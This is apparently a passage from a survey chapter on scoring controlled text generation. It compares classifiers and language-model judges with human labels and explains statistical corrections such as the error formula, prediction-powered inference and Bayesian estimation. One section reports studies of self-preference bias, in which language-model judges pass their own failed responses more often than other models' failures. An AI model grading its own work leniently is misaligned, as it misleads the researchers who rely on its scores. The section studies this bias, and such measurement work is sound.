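A general model can also test whether a trained classifier is biased. Lorandi and Belz (2026) used one this way in *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*. QLoRA trains a small add-on module while the language model stays fixed. Lorandi and Belz trained one topic module on AG News and another on DBPedia, a set of short descriptions of people, places and things, and tried several ways of combining them.

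Lorandi and Belz scored topic with the same three AG News classifiers as in their earlier comparison of 12 systems. These classifiers could favour the AG News module, so they rescored the texts with Command R+, a general model from Cohere. They listed the four topics in the prompt and instructed the model to reply with one of them. Like GPT-3.5 in Sun and colleagues' test, Command R+ chose from fixed classes, but it needed no further training.

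The two sets of scores were closely related, with Pearson correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 and rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 across five test sets. The best-scoring setting changed in only two of 15 comparisons, which covered three language models on each of the five test sets. Lorandi and Belz conclude that classifier bias had no adverse effect.

That is true of which systems win, but not of how much they win by. Many of the gaps between systems shrank, and a correlation stays high if every gap shrinks by the same proportion. The table gives topic success rates in per cent for Llama 3 8B on openings from AG News.

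| Setting | AG News classifiers | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|
| AG News module | 90.7 | 84.5 |
| Both modules, outputs added | 88.8 | 84.3 |
| One module trained on both datasets | 81.6 | 75.5 |
| DBPedia module | 71.7 | 78.8 |
| No module | 64.6 | 75.7 |

When Command R+ replaces the classifiers as judge, the AG News module's lead over the DBPedia module falls from 19 points to 6. The module trained on both datasets is 17 points better than no module according to the classifiers, but no better according to Command R+.

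This is probably because the trained classifiers reject some texts that are on topic but don't read like AG News. Random mistakes by Command R+ would not easily explain it, because with four classes they would pull every score towards 25%, whereas the score without a module rose by 11 points. Human labels for the texts on which the two methods disagree would show whether the classifiers are rejecting on-topic texts.

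### A judge that reads the constraint

Xu, Xu and colleagues used a judge without fixed classes in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026). Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers sentiment, personality and language features, each at three levels of detail. Level 1 sets what to express, such as enthusiasm. Level 2 sets how to express it, such as with celebratory emphasis. Level 3 requires specific wording, such as the word "hooray".

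GPT-4.1 mini grades each response from 0 to 4 on three scales: how well it expresses the requested concept, how closely it relates to the question, and how fluent it is. In outline, the prompt for relatedness has these parts:

- a role, as an impartial judge of whether a text is related to an instruction
- a rule to consider only the topic and ignore grammar, coherence and informativeness
- the five grades, with an example of each
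- steps for comparing the main topic and key concepts of the instruction and the text
- the instruction and the text
- a format for the answer, with an explanation followed by the grade

| Grade | Meaning | Instruction about | Text about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Completely unrelated | cooking pasta | car maintenance |
| 1 | Minimally related | Python programming | species of snake |
| 2 | Somewhat related | training neural networks | the history of machine learning |
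| 3 | Clearly related | the backpropagation algorithm | gradient descent in neural networks |
| 4 | Highly related | implementing dropout in PyTorch | using dropout layers in PyTorch |

Xu and colleagues call this grade the Instruction Score, but it measures only whether the text and the instruction share a topic. It also leaves little room for improvement, since the models averaged between 3.7 and 4.0 even without steering. The concept grade comes closer to checking whether a text follows the constraint. On its scale of 0 to 4, a text gets a 0 if the concept is absent, a 1 if it only tacks on the concept's name, and a 4 if the concept is its main theme.

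### From grades to passes

To turn grades into a success rate, an evaluator has to choose the lowest grade that counts as a pass. Xu and colleagues set no threshold and report average grades, which can't be converted into success rates. Suppose one model's ten texts get six 4s and four 0s, and another's get four 3s and six 2s. Both average 2.4. If the lowest pass is 3, the first model succeeds 60% of the time and the second 40%. If it is 2, the first model's rate is still 60%, but the second's rises to 100%.

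A score of 3 on the relatedness scale would be a sensible threshold for a topic constraint, because a 2 covers texts on a distinctly different subtopic. Researchers need to fix any threshold before they see the results, or they could pick the one that favours the system they prefer.

The table shows the average concept grades for sentiment on Llama 3.1 8B. DiffMean and RePS steer the model by changing its internal activations. DiffMean adds the average difference between activations for texts with and without the concept, while RePS learns the change through training.

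| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Prompt without examples | 3.12 | 2.93 | 2.38 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.21 | 3.26 | 2.71 |
| DiffMean | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0.00 |
| RePS | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0.72 |

Prompting did best overall on all three models that Xu and colleagues tested, as it did in most of Ashok and Póczos's tasks. Steering could compete with prompting at level 1. On Gemma 2 9B, for example, RePS scored 3.27 for sentiment and the better prompt scored 2.97. Steering mostly failed at level 3, because steering towards enthusiasm in general rarely produces the exact word "hooray".

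Xu and colleagues also had people grade 432 of the texts for the concept. The rank correlation between these grades and GPT-4.1 mini's was 0.86 overall. It was highest at level 3 (0.96), where a simple word search could often check the constraint, and lower at level 1 (0.81), where the constraints are broad and need a judge. These correlations are much higher than CTRLEval's, but the two tests aren't comparable because Xu and colleagues' sample included unsteered texts, many of which plainly lacked the concept and so were easy to grade.

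### Checklists of yes-or-no questions

Splitting the instruction into yes-or-no questions also avoids an arbitrary threshold. The benchmark InFoBench (2024) does this for complex instructions and reports the share of all questions answered yes. Like keyword coverage, this share gives partial credit to a text that meets only some of its constraints.

One InFoBench instruction is to write two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The checklist covers whether the text has exactly two sentences, avoids the letter, and is grammatical. A program can check the first two more reliably than a language model judge can, so a careful evaluator would use the judge only for grammar.

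Later benchmarks apply the same approach to more realistic requests. *WildIFEval* (2025) uses instructions from real users. *SEQUOR* (2026) covers longer conversations, and its judge checks every constraint still in force after each turn. *SEQUOR* selected that judge by having other models write answers that deliberately met or broke a constraint, then measuring how often each candidate judge could tell them apart. Deliberate violations are probably easier to spot than accidental ones, so this test may overstate how well the judge does on ordinary answers. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests judges on several responses of varying quality to each of 842 instructions with checklists.

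*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on 653 constraints from InFoBench and a similar benchmark, ComplexBench. The constraints cover format, length, style and factual accuracy as well as content. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the responses. Human annotators decided whether each response met, partly met or failed each constraint, and the judges had to give the same labels.

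The table's results are in per cent, and the commercial models had reasoning turned on. F1 combines precision (how often a judge is right when it assigns a label) and recall (the share of that label's true cases it finds). Macro-F1 averages F1 over the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The last two columns show how often the judge's label changed. "Repeats" is the share of constraints for which five runs with the same prompt didn't all agree, and "new layout" is the average share of labels that changed when Lee and colleagues reordered or reformatted the prompt. The row for a judge that always answers yes is calculated from the human labels.

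| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Repeats | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 59.8 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3 | 52.9 | 24.2 | 6.3 |
| Always yes | 85.0 | 30.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.8 | 60.3 | 14.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83.6 | 56.9 | 14.8 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8 | 63.7 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.9 | 61.6 | 14.7 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0 | 44.1 | 35.4 | 10.5 |

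The responses met 555 of the 653 constraints, so a judge that always answered yes would be right 85% of the time. Only two of the seven judges beat that, both by less than one percentage point. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a judge when most texts comply, and it gets worse as models improve and failures become rarer. Macro-F1 shows that the judges detect some failures and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most balanced.

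All the judges had the most trouble with partly met constraints. Lee and colleagues examined the errors of some judges and found that these judges labelled such constraints as met more often than as partly met. For a topic constraint, the equivalent might be a text that mentions astronomy and then drifts into another subject. If a judge passes many such texts, the success rate will be higher than it would be under a stricter standard.

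Changing the layout affects individual verdicts more than the overall success rate. When a new layout affected whether a label was correct, it turned right labels into wrong ones about as often as the reverse, so these errors partly cancel in an average over many texts. They still matter when someone uses a verdict to reject a particular text, or to choose between two models whose success rates differ by a point or two.

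### Judges and their own texts

GPT-3.5 was not shown the constraint in Sun and colleagues' test. A judge that is shown what the text was meant to do may score it too generously if it also wrote the text. High scores for its own work don't prove this, because the work may be good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own responses with separate reference judgements, and finds self-preference in reasoning models too.

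*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses IFEval, where a program can check whether a response failed. For each of 12 judges, the paper divides how often the judge wrongly passes its own failed responses by how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. The ratio was above 1 for 11 judges, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two, Qwen3 235B (1.30) and Gemma 3 27B (1.08). GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but its interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53, so the result is compatible with no bias or a large one.

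When a model judges its own texts, bias raises its success rate more if it fails more often. Suppose 10% of a model's texts fail, and as a judge it wrongly passes 30% of other models' failures. If it is 1.3 times as likely to pass its own failures, it would pass 39% of them. Its success rate would then be 0.9 percentage points higher than if it passed 30%. This effect is small for a model that usually complies, but it could still decide a close ranking.

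Self-preference can be larger when the criteria are subjective. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, the study found that it shifted scores by up to 10 points, and that it was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy. Sentiment is probably more like communication, since no program can settle whether a sentence sounds hopeful.

### Several judges, fixed versions

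A common remedy is to use judges from several model families and take a majority vote. In the IFEval test, a committee of five was at least as accurate as each of its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. As with the topic classifiers, voting can't remove errors that most of the judges share. Dropping criteria on which the judges often disagree can also help, but those criteria are likely to be the hardest, so the success rate is then for an easier test.

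Voting also doesn't keep scores comparable over time. The developer of a hosted judge can update or withdraw it, and a new version may produce a different success rate for the same texts. Changing the judge's settings can also affect its labels. In Lee and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 84.8% with reasoning turned on, but the share of constraints it labeled inconsistently across repeated runs rose from 2.9% to 14.1%.

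Researchers can reduce this problem by using a dated version or a downloadable model, and by publishing the full prompt, settings and threshold. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a reporting checklist, which begins with whether the judge scored model outputs directly or labelled other text. A fixed version still makes mistakes, but it applies the same standard to every system, apart from random variation between runs. If the judge has to change, researchers who have kept the old texts can score them with both versions to see how much of a new result comes from the judge.

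## How far do the scores match human judgement, and can they be corrected?

Researchers usually defend an automatic success rate by showing that the checker agrees with people. For the CoDI-Eval tests, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions* reports that classifiers agreed with human judgements on 94.5% of responses for sentiment, 98.5% for topic and 89.5% for instructions that combine the two. Chen, Xu and colleagues drew 100 instructions per task, collected GPT-3.5's responses with and without examples in the prompt, and judged the resulting 200 responses per task by hand. The classifiers disagreed with them on 11 responses for sentiment, 3 for topic and 21 for the combined instructions.

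Agreement measures how often the checker is wrong, but the bias in a success rate depends on which way it is wrong:

measured rate − true rate = share wrongly passed − share wrongly rejected

If the 21 errors on the combined task were split evenly between wrong passes and wrong rejections, they would cancel and the success rate would be right. If they were all of one kind, the rate would be off by 10.5 points, so GPT-3.5's true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 87%, compared with its score of 76.1%. On topic, three errors in 200 can shift the rate by at most 1.5 points, so GPT-3.5's topic score is fairly reliable.

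Relying on the automatic scores is less safe for other models, because all the responses judged by people came from GPT-3.5. Suppose a sentiment classifier passes 96% of compliant texts and 20% of non-compliant ones. For a model that complies 90% of the time, its labels would match human judgements on 94.4% of texts and the measured success rate would be 88.4%, both close to the published figures for GPT-3.5. For a model that complies 40% of the time, the measured rate would be 50.4%, which is too high because the weaker model produces more non-compliant texts that the classifier can pass by mistake.

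### People and the PPLM classifier

The PPLM tests from the steering era had both human and classifier scores for sentiment. Three people judged whether both, one or neither of the texts in each pair, which came from different systems, had the requested sentiment, and the majority answer was used. The table gives the percentage of texts with the requested sentiment.

| System | People | Classifier |
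|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 19.3 | 52.2 |
| GPT-2, best of several samples | 41.5 | 62.2 |
| PPLM, one sample | 39.6 | 64.4 |
| PPLM, best of several samples | 73.7 | 78.8 |
| CTRL | 76.7 | 96.6 |
| Weighted decoding | 18.9 | 52.2 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned for positivity | 13.3 | 77.8 |

The classifier gave every system a higher score than people did. The gap was 33 points for unsteered GPT-2 and 5 for the full PPLM method. Much of the difference probably comes from neutral text, because people could judge a text to be neither positive nor negative, while the two-class classifier had to choose one.

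In the last row, the classifier rated the fine-tuned model about as highly as the full PPLM method, yet people found the requested sentiment in only 13.3% of its texts. This model was tested only on requests for positive text, so a classifier biased towards "positive" would inflate its score.

The human scores are also inexact. People's scores for the full PPLM method ranged from 61.1% to 84.4%, depending on which system's texts they compared it with.

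### Ten thousand stories, three checkers

In *Do NOT Classify and Count*, Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026) measured how far checkers' labels differ from people's on text from newer models. They asked three models to write 10,000 very short stories each, giving a title and a positive, neutral or negative sentiment for every story. Two researchers in computational linguistics labelled the sentiment of 100 stories per model, using the same 100 titles for every model, and settled disagreements by discussion.

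Three checkers then labelled all the stories. One was a small, publicly available DistilBERT classifier, and the other two were general models, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-5, prompted to classify sentiment. The table shows the percentage of stories that passed.

| Generator | People (100 stories) | DistilBERT | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87 | 60.9 | 72.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 80 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 74.3 |
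| Mistral-7B | 76 | 59.9 | 70.5 | 74.6 |

Every checker scored every generator lower than human judges did. The checkers' scores for the same Llama-3.3-70B stories range over 19 points. Each score looks precise, because with 10,000 stories the sampling error is only about one point either way. The human figure is much less precise, with a 95% interval from 79% to 92%, but only GPT-5's score falls inside that interval, and only barely.

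The DistilBERT classifier also scored Llama-2-7B above Llama-3.3-70B, while people scored Llama-3.3-70B seven points higher. GPT-5 reversed the order of the two smaller models, but the 0.3-point difference is within sampling error.

Using only 100 human labels per generator, Saaro and colleagues estimate an 85% probability that Llama-3.3-70B is better than Llama-2-7B. If they treat the DistilBERT classifier's passes as correct, the probability is 0%. This false certainty is their main objection to classify and count, the practice of reporting a checker's passes without correcting for its errors.

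### The error formula

Two numbers describe a checker's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of compliant texts that it passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-compliant texts that it passes. If a share p of all texts complies, the passes consist of TPR × p compliant texts and FPR × (1 − p) non-compliant ones:

measured rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Even a good checker gives a biased rate. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a model that complies 30% of the time scores 34%, and one that complies 90% of the time scores 82%. The weaker model's score is too high and the stronger one's is too low, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the point at which the bias changes direction, which in the notation used here is

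p = FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR)

In this example it is 50%. Above that point, raw scores understate how often a model complies, and the bias grows as models improve.

Solving the first equation for p gives a correction:

p = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The labelled stories supply the two error rates. People accepted 87 of Llama-3.3-70B's 100 stories. Of these, the DistilBERT classifier passed 60, Llama 3.2 3B passed 72 and GPT-5 passed 75. None of the three passed any of the other 13, so the estimated FPR is zero and the correction is a simple division:

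- DistilBERT: 60.9% ÷ (60/87) = 88.4%
- Llama 3.2 3B: 72.0% ÷ (72/87) = 87.0%
- GPT-5: 79.7% ÷ (75/87) = 92.5%

The range shrinks from 19 points to 5.5. The same calculation for the other generators gives the following percentages.

| Generator | People | DistilBERT, corrected | Llama 3.2 3B, corrected | GPT-5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 92.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 80 | 92.4 | 81.9 | 83.9 |
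| Mistral-7B | 76 | 84.3 | 81.6 | 82.6 |

The published error counts for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B add up to 98 and 96 stories rather than 100, so their false positive rates are slightly uncertain.

Most of the corrected rates are higher than the human ones. The labelled stories may have been a little harder than average, since the checkers nearly always passed a smaller share of them than of the full set. For example, GPT-5 passed 79.7% of all Llama-3.3-70B's stories but 75% of the labelled ones.

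The correction also does not fix the DistilBERT classifier's ranking, which still puts Llama-2-7B ahead. The formula uses the human labels only to estimate the checker's error rates. It does not use the direct evidence that people accepted 87 stories from one model and 80 from the other.

CoDI-Eval's agreement figures alone aren't enough to correct its scores in this way, because a single figure doesn't separate the true positive rate (TPR) from the false positive rate (FPR).

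### When the correction is unstable

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J. An error of one point in the measured rate becomes 1.25 points in the corrected rate if J is 0.8, and five points if J is 0.2. When J is zero, the checker passes compliant and non-compliant texts equally often, so its score contains no information about compliance.

Errors in the estimated TPR also affect the corrected rate, and with 100 labels they are large. If the DistilBERT classifier had passed 52 of the 87 compliant stories instead of 60, the corrected rate for Llama-3.3-70B would have been an impossible 102%.

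Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a variance for the corrected rate that accounts for both the large automatically scored sample and the small human-labelled one. For Llama-3.3-70B, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 13 points with the DistilBERT classifier and about 8 with each of the other two checkers. The 100 human labels alone give a margin of about 7 points. The simple correction removes most of the bias, but here it is less precise than using only the human labels.

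They also work out when the corrected rate is more precise than human labels alone. Suppose a checker is equally good at recognising compliant and non-compliant texts, and can label an unlimited number of them. If it is right 90% of the time, the correction helps for true success rates between about 17% and 83%. At 95% accuracy, the range widens to 6–94%. Below about 85% accuracy, the correction never helps.

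Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Sentiment and topic may be easier to judge than overall preference, but strong models often have success rates near 100%, where a checker has to be very accurate to be worth using.

### Why each generator needs its own labels

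Estimating a checker's error rates once and using them for every generator would take less work than estimating them separately for each one. This works only if the checker's error rates are the same for all the generators.

The DistilBERT classifier ranks Llama-2-7B above Llama-3.3-70B, which suggests that its error rates may differ between generators. If its TPR and FPR were the same for both models, and the TPR were higher than the FPR, the model that complied more often would also get the higher score, apart from sampling error. So either Llama-2-7B really does comply more often, or the classifier's error rates differ between the two. The classifier passed 69% of the compliant labelled stories from each model, which doesn't show such a difference, but samples of 80 and 87 stories are too small to rule it out.

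In the PPLM results, the error formula fits the human and classifier scores for unsteered GPT-2 and the full PPLM method if the classifier has a true positive rate of 92% and a false positive rate of 43%. With these rates, the formula predicts classifier scores of 63% for GPT-2 with several samples, 62% for PPLM with one sample and 52% for weighted decoding. All three predictions are within about two points of the actual scores.

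But it predicts 80% for CTRL, which scored 96.6%, and 49% for the fine-tuned model, which scored 77.8%. CTRL was told to write reviews and the classifier was trained on film reviews, so the sentiment of CTRL's texts may have been unusually easy to recognise. A correction based on PPLM's texts would have given CTRL an estimated true rate above 100%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting a judge's scores with the same error rates for two models can badly distort the comparison between them. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and language models judged whether the answers were right. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead of Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge and shared error rates, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49 points behind).

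The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Judging sentiment is a different task from judging biology answers, and J may seldom be so low for sentiment, but the same arithmetic applies.

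Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates between models, but sharing them can mislead even without one. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

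### A Bayesian correction

Saaro and colleagues use a method called Bayesian Classify and Count, which combines the human success rate with the checker's error rates. It treats p, the TPR and the FPR as unknown and finds which combinations fit all the data. For GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, it works as follows:

1. The human labels give a first estimate of p. With 87 successes and 13 failures, this is a Beta(88, 14) distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that peaks at 0.87.
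2. The checker's results on the labelled stories give similar curves for its error rates. GPT-5 passed 75 compliant stories and rejected 12, so the TPR follows Beta(76, 13). It passed none of the 13 non-compliant ones, so the FPR follows Beta(1, 14), which peaks at zero but still allows an FPR of several per cent.
3. For any combination of the three values, the error formula predicts the pass rate on the 9,900 unlabelled stories. A binomial distribution then gives the probability of the number of passes that GPT-5 actually recorded.
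4. A sampling algorithm draws many combinations, favouring those that are likely under all the curves and also predict the recorded number. The spread of p among these draws is the final estimate.

Here the first estimates predict a pass rate of about 75%, but GPT-5 passed nearly 80% of the stories. The simple correction keeps the TPR fixed, so p has to account for the whole difference and rises to 92.5%. The Bayesian model also allows the TPR to be higher than its estimate from the labelled stories, so p rises only to about 89%.

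The variances and label values that Saaro and colleagues publish imply average estimates of 86% to 89% for Llama-3.3-70B, whichever checker supplies the labels. The estimates are 81% to 84% for Llama-2-7B and about 80% for Mistral-7B. Even with the DistilBERT classifier, Llama-3.3-70B now ranks first, with a 74% probability of being better than Llama-2-7B.

### What an automatic label is worth

Saaro and colleagues express the precision of the final estimate as a number of human labels. They use the sum of the Beta distribution's parameters, which roughly equals the number of labels behind it. For Llama-3.3-70B's stories labelled by GPT-5, the estimate is as precise as one based on about 204 human labels. Since 100 human labels were actually used, GPT-5's 9,900 additional labels added as much precision as about 104 human labels would, the highest value for any text generator. The lowest was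 28, for the DistilBERT classifier on the same model's stories.

Running the checker on a million more stories would barely reduce the uncertainty, because the pass rate is already known to within a percentage point. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the TPR, which is estimated from 87 stories. More human labels reduce that uncertainty and make the automatic labels more useful. In simulations with 500 human labels, adding GPT-5's labels helped about as much as adding 480 more human labels.

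In both cases, using GPT-5 was roughly as good as having twice as many human labels, and theory suggests that this is close to the most it could add. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

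GPT-5 agreed with people on 88 of Llama-3.3-70B's 100 stories, and Llama succeeded on 87, so this case is near the boundary of their result. A checker can save more when it is clearly more accurate than the generator, but this gets harder as generators improve.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the score without estimating the TPR and FPR separately. It measures how far the checker's pass rate is from the human one on the labelled texts, then adds that difference to the checker's pass rate on the rest:

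estimate = checker's rate on unlabelled texts + (human rate − checker's rate on labelled texts)

For GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, this gives 79.7 + (87 − 75), or 91.7%. The estimate is unbiased if the labelled texts are a random sample of the same generator's output.

A refined version, PPI++, decides how much weight to give the checker:

estimate = human rate + λ × (checker's rate on unlabelled texts − checker's rate on labelled texts)

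Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the checker. The best value depends on how closely the checker's verdicts follow the human ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, it is about 0.5 with GPT-5 as the checker and 0.3 with the DistilBERT classifier. The table compares the methods on this model's stories, for which the human pass rate was 87%. The PPI and PPI++ figures are calculated from the published counts, using the total pass rate as the rate on unlabelled texts.

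| Method | DistilBERT | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 60.9 | 72.0 | 79.7 |
| Error formula | 88.4 | 87.0 | 92.5 |
| PPI | 87.9 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| PPI++ | 87.3 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| Bayesian | 87 | 86 | 89 |

PPI++ and the Bayesian method give nearly the same results for a mathematical reason. The Bayesian method fits p, the TPR and the FPR together to the same data that PPI++ uses. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that for pass-or-fail labels and large samples, PPI++ is as precise as fitting these three quantities by maximum likelihood, and that no standard method is more precise. They also prove that ordinary PPI is more precise than the error formula unless the checker is perfect.

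Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. For each pair of models, they treated 10% of the human votes (41 to 49 votes) as known and tried to estimate the win rate across all the human votes. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the error formula, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

The error formula's intervals therefore covered most of the possible range. Even the PPI++ intervals were at least as wide as the 24 to 26 points that so few votes would give alone at a win rate near 50%. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, too low for their verdicts to add much to the votes.

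One advantage of the error formula over PPI is that it can be reused for a generator with a different compliance rate, provided the checker's TPR and FPR stay the same. Suppose a checker has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, and the labelled texts come from a generator that complies 87% of the time. The checker passes 80.9% of them, so PPI adds 6.1 points. For a generator that complies 50% of the time, the checker passes 55%, and reusing the PPI correction gives 61.1%. The error formula gives (55 − 20) ÷ 70, which is the correct 50%.

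Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer the error formula because labelled sets often come from an earlier collection with a different success rate. But the formula's advantage depends on the TPR and FPR staying the same, and they did not in Fiedler's biology test. If each generator has its own randomly chosen labelled texts, neither the success rate nor the error rates have to match those of another collection, and PPI++ or the Bayesian method is the better choice.

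### Whose judgement counts as correct

All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. In Saaro and colleagues' study, the two annotators independently agreed on 257 of the 300 stories (86%) before discussing the rest. GPT-5's pass-or-fail verdicts matched their final labels about as often, although choosing among three sentiments leaves more room for disagreement than choosing between pass and fail.

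The labels also depend on the instructions given to the annotators. In one example from their guidelines, a woman's car skids and hits a lamppost, leaving her shaken but unharmed. The story is labelled neutral, though many readers would call it negative. If the request was for a neutral story, a checker that labels it negative is wrong under these guidelines. A corrected rate estimates how often these two annotators would accept a story, and other annotators with other guidelines might accept more or fewer.

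Saaro and colleagues call their tasks toy tasks. The stories have fewer than five sentences, the text test covers only sentiment, and they used the checkers without adapting them to stories. A checker trained on similar stories might replace more human labels. A topic test with many overlapping classes might need more labels to begin with.

Their model also uses a single success rate for all three sentiments, although the generators failed more often on neutral stories. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of positive and negative requests and 65% of neutral ones. Its success rate on the full set, where 30% of requests are neutral, is 86%. If 40 of the 100 labelled stories are neutral, the expected human rate falls to 83%, and the checker's error rates may also change. Researchers can avoid this by labelling a fixed number of stories for each sentiment, correcting each success rate separately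 and averaging them in the proportions of the full set. With only 100 labels, though, each correction would be based on about 33 stories.

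## Can a model score well without following the instruction?

Human labels and statistical corrections deal with a checker's mistakes. Even if they worked perfectly, so that every text that passed really was positive, on topic or complete with its keywords, a model could still score well when the instruction had little effect on it. It may write that kind of text anyway, or it may meet the constraint in a way no user would want.

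### What the model writes unasked

A model that writes mostly positive text by default will usually pass when told to be positive. The table gives invented figures for two models that write film reviews. Each figure is the percentage of reviews that are positive.

| Instruction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| "Be positive" | 95 | 82 |
| "Be negative" | 40 | 78 |

A study that tested only "be positive" would report success rates of 95% and 82%, and both models would seem to follow instructions well. But model B writes nearly the same mix of reviews whatever the instruction. Subtracting the rate without the instruction makes this visible:

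effect of the instruction = success rate with it − success rate without it

The instruction "be positive" raises the success rate by 15 points for model A and 2 points for model B. For "be negative", the success rate is 20% without an instruction. With the instruction, it rises by 40 points to 60% for model A and by 2 points to 22% for model B.

Testing the opposite instruction can replace the baseline. The share of positive reviews differs between the two instructions by 55 points for model A and 4 points for model B. Each difference is the sum of the two instructions' effects on that model. The baseline is still worth reporting because it shows how much the score could have risen. Model A gained only 15 points on "be positive", but its baseline was already 80%, so it could have gained at most 20.

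Models differ in how positively they write by default, so each needs its own sentiment baseline. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compares model-written sentences with human ones on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1. The human sentences averaged 0.135, Gemma's 0.146, Llama's 0.160 and GPT-4o's 0.260. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, uses the term "positivity bias" for models' tendency to write more positively than people.

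Comparing scores with a baseline can also change which constraint looks hardest. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) started with a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, then trained it to write only about people in one profession and to make half of the biographies about women. The table gives the percentage of biographies that were about someone in the required profession.

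| Profession | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5 | 92.9 | 75.4 |
| Art | 11.4 | 88.6 | 77.2 |
| Business | 10.1 | 82.4 | 72.3 |
| Science | 1.2 | 74.7 | 73.5 |

The final rates for sports and science differ by 18 points, but the gains differ by only 2, so most of the apparent difference in control existed before the training.

Baselines matter less for required keywords, because a model seldom uses a particular word unless asked to. In Khalifa and colleagues' tests, ordinary GPT-2 used "US" in about 0.7% of its texts and "amusing" in about 0.006%.

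### Asking for the opposite

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) asked models for the sentiment of short film-review extracts, then repeated the test with an instruction to give the opposite sentiment. The third column of the table shows how often a model still gave the true sentiment in the second test, as a percentage of the extracts it had labelled correctly in the first.

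| Model | Correct with the usual instruction | True sentiment kept despite the opposite instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 82.5 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.1 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.0 | 8.6 |

The smallest model scores less than 10 points below the largest when given the usual instruction, but when given the opposite instruction, it nearly always keeps doing what the usual one asked for. These figures are averages over three wordings, and the middle-sized models were very sensitive to the wording. For the 9B model, the standard deviation across the three was 37 points.

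The design carries over to controlled generation, but the percentages don't, because these models were reading text rather than writing it. For example, a request for a gloomy account of a birthday party tests sentiment control better than a request for a cheerful one, since few models would write the gloomy version by default.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) applies the same idea to larger models, with 1,012 questions that go against habits learned in training. Some ask for advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks, and others ask for a deliberately wrong answer. On the English questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 out of 100, GPT-5 73.7 and GPT-4.1 50.3. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 34.4 overall and zero on the deliberately wrong answers. None of the eight question types is about sentiment or topic, but the results show that 2025 models could still follow a trained habit when the instruction ruled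 it out.

### Listing the words

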